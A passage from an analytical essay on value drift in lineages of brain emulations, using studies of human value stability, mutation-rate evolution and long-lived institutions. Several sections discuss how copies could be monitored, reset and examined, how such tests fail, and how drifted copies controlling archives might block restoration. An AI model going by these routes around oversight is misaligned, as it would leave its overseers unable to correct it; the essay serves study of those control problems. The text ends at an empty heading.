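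Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) shows how to separate this noise from real change. If $\rho$ is the reliability of the questionnaire and $s$ is the correlation between people's true values one year and the next, the correlation after $t$ years should be

$$r_t = \rho\, s^t$$

Correlations over two intervals are enough to find both unknowns. One study questioned engaged couples in the 1930s and again twenty years later. For religious values, the correlation was 0.75 after one year and 0.60 after twenty, so $s = (0.60/0.75)^{1/19}$, or about 0.988. Across the six kinds of value in that study, $s$ ranged from 0.96 to 0.99. The Dutch surveys used a different questionnaire in a different century and were two years apart on average. The same calculation gives a similar figure for them, about 0.981.

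A yearly correlation of 0.981 compounds to about 0.83 after ten years and 0.38 after fifty. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who now cares more than the average person about tradition, for example, has about an 81 per cent chance of still doing so in ten years and a 63 per cent chance in fifty. Pure chance would give 50 per cent. A typical working emulation is decades older than her original was at the scan, so her values could have changed a lot without anything unusual happening to her.

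Change may not keep accumulating like this. Replication Index describes a rival model in which part of a person's character never changes, and some evidence on personality traits supports it. In one study, the correlation between traits at the start and end of college was 0.68, and between the end of college and age 40 it was 0.62. If changes accumulated, the correlation across the whole period would be 0.68 × 0.62, or 0.42, but it was 0.55. By one estimate, permanent causes account for more than half of the differences between people's traits. If values work the same way, the accountant's values would vary around a fixed centre instead of moving ever further from it. The two models make similar predictions for ten years, but over two centuries the correlation would fall to near zero if changes accumulated and stay above a half under the rival model.

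Political attitudes seem to last especially well. Sears and Funk (1999), in *Evidence of the Long-Term Persistence of Adults' Political Predispositions*, used data on 1,272 unusually intelligent Americans from about age 30 to retirement. Their party loyalties and ideology correlated at 0.65 over 37 years, and about two-thirds ended with the party preference they had started with. The party system was fairly steady for most of that time, so these people faced less pressure to change than an emulation might.

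How stable a value is also depends on how much the person cares about it. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. The average correlation between the two surveys was 0.55, but for people who ranked a value highly it was about 0.77. For the pursuit of wealth, it was 0.92 among people near the top of the scale and 0.25 among those near the bottom. A company that wants lasting loyalty should therefore look for originals who already care a great deal about loyalty.

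Caring for the people close to you was an exception, with a correlation of about 0.50 at both ends of the scale. This is a problem for Shulman's suggestion that people choose the first emulations for their benevolence, because a very kind person's kindness may be no steadier than anyone else's. Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms push everyone to behave kindly, however much they personally value it. If so, kindness could depend on norms that might not exist in an emulation economy.

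Age at scanning matters too. Lubinski, Schmidt and Benbow (1996), in *A 20-Year Stability Analysis of the Study of Values*, retested 203 gifted 13-year-olds after twenty years and found an average correlation of 0.37. The engaged couples, who were already adults, averaged 0.49 over the same interval on an earlier version of the test. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, analysed two German panels of 18 and 26 years and found that values kept changing until about age 40. A 50-year-old original would probably be a safer start than a student, though she would have less recent practice at learning new kinds of work.

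### What these studies miss

A correlation doesn't measure change that everyone shares. If everyone came to value order more by the same amount, their relative positions would stay the same and the correlation would still be 1. Such changes do happen. The people in Smallenbroek and colleagues' panels put more weight on helping others and on order and tradition as they aged, and less on success and power. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* reports that adults became less materialistic and less self-interested over three years. Copies of one accountant would probably share even more of their changes than strangers do. To detect a shared change, someone would have to compare the copies with the original rather than with one another.

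The correction for noise may also hide real changes that come and go. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) reports that earlier studies found average test-retest correlations of 0.75 after six weeks but 0.56 after one to two years. The studies used different people, so the comparison is rough, but noise alone should have lowered both figures equally. Some of the difference may reflect real shifts over a few months that later reverse. An ordinary person gets over a few cynical months, but if the company saves the accountant as a template during such a period, every copy starts out cynical.

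Smallenbroek and Stanciu also warn that Leijen's sample could be unrepresentative because it includes only people who answered every survey for twelve years. They studied 10,860 people from the same Dutch panel, many of whom answered only a few times, and likewise found that values changed throughout adulthood, most among the young.

For a lineage with thousands of copies, the bigger problem is that surveys measure typical people and provide little evidence about rare ones. Even if none of Leijen's 1,599 people had turned against everything they once believed in, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 500. That would mean 20 such people among 10,000 copies, and some of Shulman's schemes could fail because of one. Nobody has followed copies of a single person, or anyone who had lived for 200 years. The surveys make it likely that most emulations would stay recognisable for a decade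 or two of subjective time, but they can't show that any particular copy would.

### Supervision by less-changed copies

Shulman's resets deal with these problems by leaving a copy no time to change, but they don't suit work that needs months of background. Forethought proposes that less-changed copies supervise the ones that have to learn. Suppose one copy of the accountant spends two years designing a new audit method. Another copy, who has spent only a week on the subject, has to approve each part before anyone uses it. She won't understand every detail, but she can refuse anything that looks disastrous by the lineage's standards. Other copies regularly retest the researcher, with quick tests at first and more thorough ones if something seems wrong.

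Whatever changed the researcher could also change her examiners. If an argument has convinced her that the lineage's aims are worthless, the examiner who asks her about it will hear the argument too. Forethought proposes using many examiners, so that even if only a few remain unconvinced, they can raise the alarm and the company can reset everyone involved.

For difficult decisions, the company could start the original again from her archived file, describe the situation to her and ask what she wants. Only the briefing could have caused her values to drift. To reduce that risk, the company could start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them debate it. The copies could also advise on how to brief the next group.

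Majority votes of this kind work very well against random drift. If each of nine copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that at least five have is about 1 in 80 million. A vote can't detect a change that affects all nine in the same way, such as the growing fondness for order in the German panels. A freshly started original can detect that change because she hasn't aged.

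Forethought expects that an institution with complicated goals would do better to keep the authoritative version of them in one place. The film specialist then wouldn't need to share the original's feelings about cathedrals. She would need to know roughly what the original would say and want to do it, and she could ask when she wasn't sure. This partly answers the worry that a lineage that tests only for loyalty leaves its other values unprotected, since the archived original still holds them. But a fault in the central source would affect every copy that relies on it, so the institution might keep several sources and settle their disagreements before anyone acts. Copies around another star would also be too far away to consult a central source.

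Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to, though it admits that it has no argument that rules out every source. Its confidence rests partly on the assumption that the institution already dominates the world, so it can use slow and expensive methods and forbid others from building faster rivals. Most of the lineages discussed so far have no such dominance, and one that earns barely enough to rent its computers can do neither of these things. At most, the argument shows that Bostrom's singleton could keep its goals once it existed.

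Forethought says that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would have "severe ethical problems if applied to human minds", and an emulation is a human mind. Designers of other kinds of AI might build minds that such treatment doesn't harm. The owner of an emulation would instead have to find people who accept the treatment, as Shulman proposes, and someone who accepts deletion may not have agreed to spend years in a staged crisis first. Forethought describes the methods anyway, partly because unscrupulous people might use them.

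### Telling drift from learning

Suppose the accountant's template gives a tenth of its lineage's income to a cathedral fund. One copy spends a year on bankruptcies and comes back wanting to give the money to families who have lost their homes. She may have learned something about suffering that the template would also want to know, or a year of distressing interviews may have changed what she cares about. The change counts as value drift only if her earlier self would not have endorsed it. But her earlier self doesn't know what she now knows, and teaching it to that earlier self might change those values too.

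Forethought suggests three signs of drift:

- The new wishes plainly contradict something the original stated clearly. If she had written that the cathedral money must never go to anything else, the case would be easy.
- A less-informed copy hears a fair summary of the new view and is confident that it breaks a rule she never wanted broken.
- The conclusion depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which a copy hears the arguments. If fresh copies side with the families when they hear the interviews first, and with the builders when they see the plans first, the year's work may have persuaded her without teaching her much.

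These signs would be enough to decide many cases, but the second can make learning look like drift, because a fair summary may leave out the experience that justified the change. For example, someone who has never been ill may hear a fair summary of why a friend now values health above success and still think the friend has lost her ambition.

Such mistakes could be common even with good tests. Suppose that in one year, 10 of a lineage's 1,000 templates drift, and another 100 change in ways the original would endorse if she understood them. The tests catch 9 of the 10 but wrongly reject 20 of the 100. Of the 29 templates the company throws away, 20 would contain something worth knowing. The company could make the tests more lenient, but more drift would get through.

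Behaviour can also change when values don't. Sears and Funk found that the racial attitudes people reported in 1940 predicted their party loyalties and ideology steadily less well until 1960, then much better in 1977, after race had returned to the centre of politics. An examiner who watched only how these people voted might have mistaken a change in the political questions for a change in their values. This also suggests that a test might miss an attitude that doesn't affect current work but would matter a great deal in different circumstances.

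An institution more concerned with preventing drift than with learning could avoid difficult questions. Forethought notes that it might choose a safe but mediocre answer whenever its copies disagreed, keep them away from troublesome arguments, or stop philosophical inquiry altogether. Values that could not withstand scrutiny could then last indefinitely. Many people hope to become wiser, and if the original did too, preventing every change would go against one of the values the lineage set out to keep.

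### What resets do to the risk

Suppose the accountant has a 1 per cent chance of drifting in each subjective year. This figure is assumed because the surveys measure gradual movement across a population, not the chance that one person abandons a goal. Her chance of drifting over a 50-year career is then $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39 per cent. For a copy that the company deletes after a week, the chance is about 0.02 per cent. With 10,000 such copies, about two would drift each week, and the next reset would remove both.

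But the company has to update the template, because tax law changes. Suppose it adds one year's lessons every generation. To learn them, a copy has to live through that year or something like it, and she becomes the next template. After 50 generations, the template has been through 50 years of learning and has the same 39 per cent chance of having drifted, even though no worker has ever run for more than a week.

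Testing each new template reduces the risk. Let $d$ be the chance of drift in a year's lessons, $c$ the share of drifted templates that the tests catch, and $n$ the number of years of lessons the template has taken in. If the company discards any template that fails and trains another from the previous one, the chance that the values have drifted is roughly

$$P = 1 - \big(1 - d(1-c)\big)^n$$

With $d$ at 1 per cent, it works out as follows:

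| Share of changes that tests catch | Risk after 50 generations | Risk after 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% |
| 50% | 22% | 92% |
| 90% | 5% | 39% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 5% |

With tests that catch 90 per cent of changes, 50 generations are fairly safe, but 500 are as risky as 50 without tests. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed can get through 500 years of lessons in six months.

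The formula has no term for the number of workers or how long they work in total. A lineage can do any amount of routine work without adding to the risk, because resets move drift from the workers to the templates. This helps, since a company can examine one template far more thoroughly than 10,000 workers. But unnoticed drift in a template is also more serious, because every copy made from it has drifted too. By comparison, if 10,000 workers each ran for 50 years and drifted independently, about 6,000 would still have their old values. Once somebody noticed the template's drift, the company could go back to an archived version, but it would lose everything the lineage had learned since then.

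Specialisation adds to the risk. A lineage with ten templates, one for each kind of accounting, has a 39 per cent chance that at least one of them drifts over 50 generations, even if its tests catch 90 per cent of changes. The lineage could use the other templates to check the one that drifted, provided they hadn't all changed in the same way.

The 90 per cent figure is also harder to maintain than it looks. Two independent tests that each catch 90 per cent of changes would together catch 99 per cent, but if both miss the same changes, they still catch only 90 per cent. The company also chooses the best performer as its next template. Suppose it trains 1,000 copies for a year, 10 of them drift and the tests catch 9. That leaves 991 candidates, including one that has drifted. If she has lost interest in everything except work, she may well be the best accountant, and the company will choose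 her. Picking the best performer can therefore turn a very small risk into a large one, unless the examiners are especially suspicious of the top candidate.

A lineage that doesn't trust its tests can still limit the risk by learning less. Without tests, the template could take in about five years' lessons before the risk reached 5 per cent, and would then have to stop. If each year's lessons raised output by 2 per cent, a rival with fifty years' lessons would produce 2.4 times as much per copy, which illustrates Hanson's objection about lost innovation. With tests that catch 90 per cent of changes, the first lineage could learn as much as the rival at the same 5 per cent risk, but it would have to pay for the tests and do without any useful lessons they wrongly rejected.

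A lineage would lose less by resetting to old templates if there were less left to learn. Forethought expects new technologies to stop disturbing people's values once people have invented all the major ones. After that, a lineage could keep the same templates almost indefinitely while losing little, but it would be keeping the values it had when the learning stopped.

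## What genetics and evolution experiments show about faithful copying

Living things face a similar trade-off between copying faithfully and allowing changes that might be useful. A cell copies its DNA before it divides, and its descendants inherit any errors, or mutations. Enzymes that proofread and repair DNA keep these errors rare. Genes encode the enzymes, so descendants inherit the error rate as well, and selection can raise or lower it.

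Most mutations that have any effect are harmful. According to *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked in 1937 why selection hadn't reduced the mutation rate to zero, and said that "no answer seems possible at present". Biologists have since worked out much of the answer and tested it on bacteria and on computer programs that copy themselves. The answer can be applied to emulations by treating value drift as mutation and guarding against drift as repair.

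### Why accurate copying spreads

Suppose two strains of bacteria live equally well on the same sugar, but one makes fewer copying errors. At first neither outgrows the other. But the more error-prone strain keeps producing damaged offspring, which grow slowly and carry the gene for error-prone copying. The gene for accurate copying spreads because more of its carriers are undamaged, even though it does nothing itself to help a cell grow.

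In a population near equilibrium in a constant environment, a new gene that affects only the mutation rate will spread if it lowers that rate. Geneticists call this the *reduction principle*. "Near equilibrium" means that the population has already adapted to its surroundings, and selection removes harmful mutations about as fast as new ones appear. Marcus Feldman found the first example in 1972, in a model of how sexual reproduction reshuffles genes. In *Unified reduction principle for the evolution of mutation, migration, and recombination* (2017), Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman proved the principle for all three processes within a single framework.

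The mathematics of the reduction principle doesn't depend on DNA. Altenberg (2012) notes that the principle also covers the cultural transmission of traditionalism. *Implications of the Reduction Principle for Cosmological Natural Selection* applies it to a speculative theory in which universes produce other universes, and finds that those with the most faithful inheritance come to dominate. Emulations copied from templates are much closer to the original genetic models than universes are.

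Accurate copying has a limited advantage, however. Altenberg (2009), in *An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci*, shows that the most a gene can gain by eliminating mutation is the difference in fitness between the fittest type and the population's average, because it only stops the production of inferior types. The principle does not apply to genes that have no effect on fitness, and selection does not favour preventing errors in them.

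### A condition for emulations

A simple model shows what this could mean for the accountant's lineage. Suppose that in each generation a share $u$ of the copies that still hold the original values drift, and that drifted copies multiply more slowly by a fraction $s$. Drifted copies never drift back. In a careless lineage, the faithful part keeps a fraction $1-u$ of its numbers each generation relative to a lineage that never drifts, while the drifted part keeps $1-s$. The faster-growing part eventually determines the growth of the whole lineage, which is

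$$\lambda_{\text{careless}} = \max(1-u,\; 1-s) = 1 - \min(u, s)$$

A second lineage guards its values. This costs it a fraction $c$ of its growth and reduces drift to $v$, so its faithful part grows by $(1-c)(1-v)$, or roughly $1-c-v$. Guarding therefore spreads when

$$c + v < \min(u, s)$$

In words, the cost of guarding plus the drift that remains must be less than both the original rate of drift and the harm that drift does to growth. Here are three invented cases, all with drift of 1 per cent a generation that guarding reduces to 0.1 per cent:

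| Growth that drifted copies lose | Share of a careless lineage that ends up drifted | Most that guarding can cost and still spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | about 0.9% |
| 0.3% | all of it | about 0.2% |
| 0% | all of it | it never spreads |

In the first case, a fifth of the careless lineage's copies grow 5 per cent more slowly, which lowers its average growth by 1 per cent, and a rival can't gain more than that by guarding perfectly against drift. In the second case, drift is so frequent and so mild that drifted copies take over the careless lineage. The lineage then grows only 0.3 per cent more slowly than one that never drifts, so a rival whose guarding slowed its growth by more than that would fall behind, even though every copy in the careless lineage has lost the original values.

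The third case would apply to a love of cathedrals, if losing it had no effect on an accountant's work. However few resources it took to guard that love, a lineage that didn't guard it would grow faster. If losing a value helped copies grow, as losing interest in evenings off might, $s$ would be negative and selection would favour the drift. The condition supports Shulman's claim for loyalty and willingness to be deleted, since copies that lose these can do a lot of damage, but it doesn't support the claim for most of what people care about.

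A method that protects everything at once can preserve even values that don't affect growth. Altenberg shows that when one gene controls the mutation rate of many others, selection for accuracy adds up across all of them. DNA repair and resets both provide this broad protection, but a test of loyalty alone does not. Altenberg also finds that a gene can spread even if it raises mutation rates in some places, provided it lowers them enough in others. A lineage might likewise gain by having its examiners check loyalty instead of attitudes to cathedrals, so harmless values would be safest where examiners could not easily leave them out.

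Even when guarding is a net advantage, it may spread slowly. Suppose that in the first case guarding itself slows growth by 0.5 per cent. The guarding lineage still grows about 0.4 per cent faster per generation than the careless one, and needs around 3,400 generations to go from one copy in a million to half the population. If a generation is one subjective year and emulations run at a thousand times human speed, that takes about three and a half calendar years. A new way of working that raised output by a few per cent could easily decide the competition before then.

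### The cost of accuracy and the role of chance

The basic models leave out the time and energy that cells spend on proofreading and repair. Accuracy can also have side effects. *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential*, a 2025 study, examined a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that mutates less than usual because it lacks one gene. When crowded, this strain can't sustain as large a population as ordinary bacteria. In the condition for emulations, $c$ stands for all such drawbacks, including examiners' time, lost skills and delays.

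The biologist Michael Lynch proposed a different limit. In any finite population, some types become common through luck, which biologists call genetic drift (unrelated to value drift). As mutation becomes rarer, each further improvement in accuracy brings a smaller advantage, until luck matters more than the advantage. At that point, according to *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates*, a more accurate variant in a population of $N$ has the same $1/N$ chance of taking over as a variant with no advantage.

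Roughly speaking, selection can't act on advantages much smaller than $1/N$. For emulations, $N$ should be closer to the number of competing lineages than to the number of copies, because copies of one template succeed or fail together. Hanson expects about 1,000 lineages to earn most of the wages, and among that many, luck would probably outweigh any advantage below about 0.1 per cent a generation. In the first case above, a lineage that spent 0.85 per cent on guarding would gain only 0.05 per cent, so it might well lose to a careless rival that happened to win a few large contracts.

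Copying whole minds makes selection for accuracy stronger than it is in most animals. In a sexual species, genetic reshuffling soon separates a gene for sloppy copying from the mutations it caused. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* describes Lynch's estimate that selection against such a gene therefore reflects only about one generation's worth of the harm. If 1 per cent of copies drift and drifted copies grow 5 per cent more slowly, one generation's harm is a 0.05 per cent loss of growth. A careless lineage of emulations would keep its drifted copies and lose the full 1 per cent, twenty times as much.

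Biologists still disagree about how much Lynch's limit explains. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) compares direct measurements of mutation rates across animals. Although some species take a thousand times as long as others to reproduce, nearly all have between about one and ten mutations per billion DNA letters in each generation. Luck alone wouldn't keep the rates so similar, so selection must be strong. Lynch's limit fits the much larger gap between single-celled organisms and animals with backbones, but whether it explains differences among mammals is less clear. The resources needed for accurate copying might set the rates instead.

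De Manuel and colleagues also report that the cells that produce human sperm accumulate mutations about ten times more slowly than neurons do. Shulman's comparison of superorganisms of emulations to multicellular bodies holds up well here. The body protects the cells that become the next generation better than the cells that do its daily work, and a company would do the same if it examined its templates closely and its short-lived workers only lightly.

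### Bacteria that became less accurate

The best-known evidence on changing mutation rates comes from the long-term evolution experiment, which the biologist Richard Lenski began with twelve populations of *E. coli*, all from one ancestor. Sniegowski (2017) describes how strains with about 100 times the normal mutation rate took over in three of the twelve, after roughly 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500 generations. By 50,000 generations this had happened in six, according to *Changing Mutation Rates*, an account on the experiment's website. These results differ from what the reduction principle might suggest, which is that copying would only become more accurate.

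Their errors make these "hypermutators" grow about 1 per cent more slowly than otherwise identical cells, and most die out. But a fault in any of a dozen or so repair genes can create a new one, so a population always contains a few. The website's example assumes that hypermutators make up 0.05 per cent of the cells. Each is 100 times as likely as an ordinary cell to produce the next beneficial mutation that takes over the population, so together they produce about one in twenty of these mutations. When a hypermutator produces one, its faulty repair gene spreads with the beneficial mutation, because bacteria in this experiment don't exchange genes. After fourteen takeovers, the chance that a hypermutator has produced at least one of them is slightly better than even. Once hypermutators reach 1 per cent of the population, they have an even chance of producing each new takeover.

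The bacteria don't contradict the reduction principle, because they don't meet its conditions. They were still adapting to life in the laboratory, so many improvements remained possible. The emulation economy would begin in much the same state. Its first workers would have minds adapted to ordinary human life, and people would be trying thousands of changes to them. Suppose one lineage in a hundred skips its tests and so tries 100 times as many changes as each of the others. About half of the major improvements would come from these careless lineages, and carelessness could spread with the improvements. Dai had a similar fear about haste.

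Mutation rates can fall again after rising. *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population* (Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) followed one of Lenski's hypermutator populations, in which a fault in one gene had raised the mutation rate about 150-fold. As the bacteria ran out of large improvements, two separate lineages appeared with changes in another gene that cut the rate by an estimated 40 to 60 per cent. The growth penalty fell from about 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

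The mutation rate fell only by half because a cell that halves its rate removes half of the penalty but still finds useful mutations 50 times as often as its ancestor did. Returning to the ancestral rate would remove the remaining penalty of about 0.5 per cent but give up nearly all of that advantage. The improved copying also did not undo the mutations that had already accumulated. If lineages of emulations followed this pattern, the survivors would become more careful late and only partly, and the values they then preserved would include changes from the earlier, less careful copying.

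The pattern is not inevitable, since half of Lenski's populations had not become hypermutators by 50,000 generations, despite starting from the same ancestor and living in the same conditions as the others. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) reports that each population had developed its own mix of faults and repairs. Which emulation lineages became careless might likewise depend heavily on which ones happened to find the first large improvements.

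### How the pace of change matters

Wei, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, kept 22 populations of *E. coli* for 1,000 days, moving some to fresh food more often than others. In populations that began with normal DNA repair and were moved every ten days, the mutation rate rose 121-fold on average, and the genetic faults responsible appeared within 59 to 99 generations. The mutation rate changed little in populations that were moved every day or every 100 days with the same dilution. The result fits a theory that sloppy copying spreads most when conditions change at an intermediate pace. When conditions change very fast, a new type loses its advantage before it can take over. When they change very slowly, selection has time to remove the sloppy strains between changes.

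Wei and colleagues also tested Lynch's limit by carrying over only a tiny fraction of some populations each day, which gave luck a larger role. Mutation rates rose by about half in the smallest populations that started with normal repair, as the limit predicts. In the smallest populations that started with a disabled repair system, rates fell by about 40 per cent, because errors were frequent enough for selection to act against them even in such small populations.

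Copying accuracy can return quickly when conditions stabilise. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports an experiment in which *E. coli* became hypermutators while adapting to rising levels of alcohol, and their mutation rates dropped during periods when the level stayed constant. The researchers found no reversal of the faults that had raised the rates, so other changes had apparently compensated for them. *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue*, a theoretical paper from 2025, likewise predicts that stress helps hypermutators and that a constant environment keeps them very rare.

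Higher mutation rates speed up adaptation only up to a point. A 2025 experiment described in *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation* exposed twelve strains of *E. coli* with raised mutation rates to five antibiotics. Resistance generally evolved faster in strains that mutated more, but the strain with the highest mutation rate was an exception. Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, followed strains with four different mutation rates for 3,000 generations and found that very high rates limited adaptation. A lineage of emulations that accepted every alteration without testing would presumably reach a similar point, where most of its templates were too damaged to be worth improving.

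These experiments are a better guide to when emulations would guard their values than to how much they would do so overall. Lineages would have the least reason to guard their values when clients, laws and software changed every few generations, and the most reason during a long stable period. A generation is the time a template takes to spread, so a law that changes once a year would be nearly constant for emulations that copy themselves every week.

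### Digital organisms that copied too faithfully

Selection can also make copying more accurate than is good for a population. Clune, Misevic and colleagues showed this in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008) using Avida, a virtual world where small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each population had 3,600 programs of 100 instructions. Programs that evolved to perform certain logical operations ran faster and so reproduced faster.

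The researchers first held the mutation rate fixed, testing fifteen rates with 50 populations each for about 15,000 generations. Populations adapted best at about 4.6 mutations per program per generation. The researchers then let the rate evolve, starting from either 10 or 0.001. In both cases it settled at less than a hundredth of the best rate. Populations that started at 10 passed through the best rate on the way down. They ended up billions of times less fit than populations held at 4.6. Fitness here means expected growth compared with the original program.

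To find out why, the researchers ran 50 contests between programs that were identical except that one kind mutated at the best long-term rate and the other never mutated. The kind that never mutated won every contest in fewer than 40 generations. It could not improve, but it produced no damaged offspring, and its rivals died out before they improved. The best long-term rate was an intermediate one, as the best level of care for a lineage might be, but selection didn't lead to it.

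This happened because many improvements required a program to get worse first. When the researchers built a simpler world in which every step towards an improvement helped, mutation rates evolved close to the best value. When they put enough harmful steps before an improvement, the rates again fell far below that value. Retraining an accountant as an engineer may be similar, because she would be of little use at either job for a while. Lineages that never retrained anyone could drive out those that did, even if engineers would eventually have earned much more. Hanson is right that a lineage with one unchanging template learns too slowly, but this experiment shows that such a lineage might still win if the benefits of learning come late.

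The seemingly opposite results from Lenski's bacteria and Clune's programs both depend on how soon improvements arrive. The bacteria could gain from single mutations, so error-prone strains often found an improvement before their errors eliminated them. The programs often needed several mutations together, and the error-prone ones died out before getting them. Whether competition would make emulations too careless or too rigid therefore depends on whether the next profitable change takes one step or several, which nobody can know yet.

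### Where emulations differ from bacteria

Unlike a bacterium, which can't know that its descendants will need a useful mutation in 200 generations, an emulated accountant can read about Clune's experiment and decide to keep retraining some of her copies. This foresight helps only if her lineage survives until the retraining becomes useful. In Avida, the mutation rate that did best in the end didn't overtake all the others until about generation 230, whereas the programs that never mutated won their contests within 40 generations.

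In *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, Vallier (2025) has begun to build a theory of "strategic replicators", or competitors with foresight. He mainly has AI systems in mind, but his definition also fits emulations well. A strategic replicator is a lasting lineage with goals and a budget that decides how many copies to run and when to retire them, and that gains or loses resources according to its performance. Vallier argues that foresight doesn't guarantee stability, because systems free to rewrite their own goals and the rules of selection can escape any stable state. He concludes that stability requires limits on what they may change. The ability to plan its own alterations would therefore protect the accountant's lineage only if the lineage also had rules about which alterations to refuse.

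Emulations can also choose what varies. A bacterium that mutates more gets more harmful mutations along with the useful ones, and it can't test them first. In Shulman's training experiments, the company avoids this by deleting the failures and leaving its main template alone, so its trainees can vary widely while the minds it copies by the million vary very little. The separation is imperfect because, as Hanson points out, nobody can cleanly divide an emulation's skills from her values. But it should make guarding against unwanted changes easier than it is for a bacterium, which has only one mutation rate to adjust.

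Rival lineages of emulations could also copy one another's methods. Lenski's accurate cells lost to a hypermutator because they had no way to obtain a beneficial mutation it had found. Among emulations, any improvement that someone can write down would give careless lineages only a temporary lead, because careful lineages could copy it. But improvements that work only on one person's brain would leave careful lineages in the same position as the accurate cells.

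The last difference is the ability to restore a backup. Lenski's team keeps frozen samples of earlier generations, which Sniegowski calls a "living fossil record", and can revive them. Unlike the bacteria, a lineage of emulations could do this for itself. Suppose that in the first case above, auditors find a fifth of the drifted copies in each generation and replace them from an archive. The drifted share of the lineage would fall from 20 to about 4 per cent, and the loss in growth from 1 to 0.2 per cent. Preventing drift would then add at most 0.2 per cent to growth, so a lineage with good backups would have much less reason to devote resources to prevention.

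Backups help only if someone wants to use them. If drifted copies earn as much as the others, the lineage has no financial reason to look for drift. If drifted copies already manage the lineage, they control the archive and may see no reason to restore people who disagree with them.

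## What long-lived human groups show about guarding goals

The founder of a company or church has a similar problem. Whoever runs it after she dies can ignore what she wanted, and she has no backup of herself to put in charge.

Several of the arguments so far appeal to how human organisations have fared. Christiano thinks new staff pull organisations towards the values of the people they can hire. One argument for an intermediate level of care is that today's most powerful societies aren't the ones that police their members' values most strictly. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that winning groups often enforce a lot of loyalty and shared values on small scales but achieve much less on large ones. Measurements of how long communes, companies and strict churches last, or how fast they grow, allow a rough check on these broad impressions.

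### Communes that demanded sacrifices

A commune survives only if its members work for the common store, but each of them would have an easier life if the others did the work. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) tested the theory that costly rules help by keeping out people who would only take advantage, since someone who doesn't care about the group is unlikely to give up alcohol or private property for it. They collected records of what 83 nineteenth-century American communes required of their members. Religious communes that demanded more tended to last longer, but secular communes gained no clear benefit from their demands.

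This suggests that rules alone don't create loyalty and work best where members already share a belief that gives the rules a purpose. Longevity could also explain some of the link, because a commune that lasts fifty years has more time to make rules and leaves more records of them. The sample includes many communes that failed, which is unusual in evidence about long-lived groups, though some that collapsed within months probably left no records.

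Longevity is a poor measure of whether a commune kept its goals. The Oneida Community in New York, founded in 1848 on shared property and group marriage, became a joint-stock company in 1881 and was later best known for its cutlery. Communes also had little influence on the society around them, so the study is better evidence about how to hold a small group together than about how to win a competition.

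### Companies with a fixed charter

In Denmark, a founder can legally bind her successors by giving her shares irrevocably to a foundation. The foundation's charter sets out its purposes, and its board usually chooses its own new members. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, explains that a government agency checks that the board follows the charter and must approve any changes to it. The agency can also replace the board, though it rarely does.

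These companies are influential. Foundations control Denmark's three largest companies, Novo Nordisk, Maersk and Carlsberg. Thomsen estimates that foundation-owned companies account for 5 per cent of Danish jobs but half of research and development and 70 per cent of the stock market's value.

They also seem to last. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, followed 394 of them from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with tens of thousands of other companies. They estimate that 30 per cent of foundation-owned companies survive past the age of 40, against 10 per cent of the rest. This comparison overstates the advantage of foundation ownership, because a founder typically sets up a foundation some 30 years after starting the company, and companies that failed before then could not become foundation-owned. But among companies that had already reached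 30, about 70 per cent of the foundation-owned ones were still going at 60, compared with 20 per cent of the others.

Founders may also choose this structure for companies that are already stable, as Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge. After they allowed for size and profits, foundation-owned companies had about 36 per cent lower odds of closing or being absorbed in a given year than other companies. Their odds were 29 per cent lower than those of family firms alone, but that difference could be due to chance. Most families have no irrevocable charter, so some of the advantage may come from having any patient owner.

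However, foundation-owned companies grow more slowly. Thomsen reports growth of 4.8 per cent a year between 2000 and 2012, compared with 6.7 per cent for other companies. One likely reason is that foundations don't like to borrow or issue shares to pay for takeovers, since this could weaken their control. If 100 companies of each kind started at the same size, and these growth and survival figures held for forty years, thirty foundation-owned companies and ten others would remain. The foundation-owned companies would each be about half the size of the others, but as a group they would be about one and a half times as large. If their true survival advantage were less than twofold, they would be the smaller group. So we can't tell from these data whether guarding a charter helps or hurts a group's overall share.

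Thomsen describes a study that compared companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar companies that didn't, and found no significant effect on performance. This suggests that the charter itself does little to hold companies back, at least at first. An earlier study found that foundation-owned companies did relatively worse as they got older. We would expect this if a charter suits the conditions it was written for, but it could also be because older companies have lost their founder's talent.

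It is less clear which goals these companies have preserved. The charter's main aim is often to keep the company going, with dividends paying for research, art or other good causes. Survival rates measure success at the first aim, but not whether the foundation's gifts still go where the founder would have sent them. In 1969 the US Congress effectively stopped American foundations from controlling companies, partly because managers were tempted to concentrate on the business and neglect the charity. Where that happens, the organisation keeps the part of its purpose that helps it survive and gradually loses the rest. Selection among emulations might similarly preserve a lineage's loyalty but lose values that don't help it survive, such as a love of cathedrals.

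### The Amish and the Hutterites

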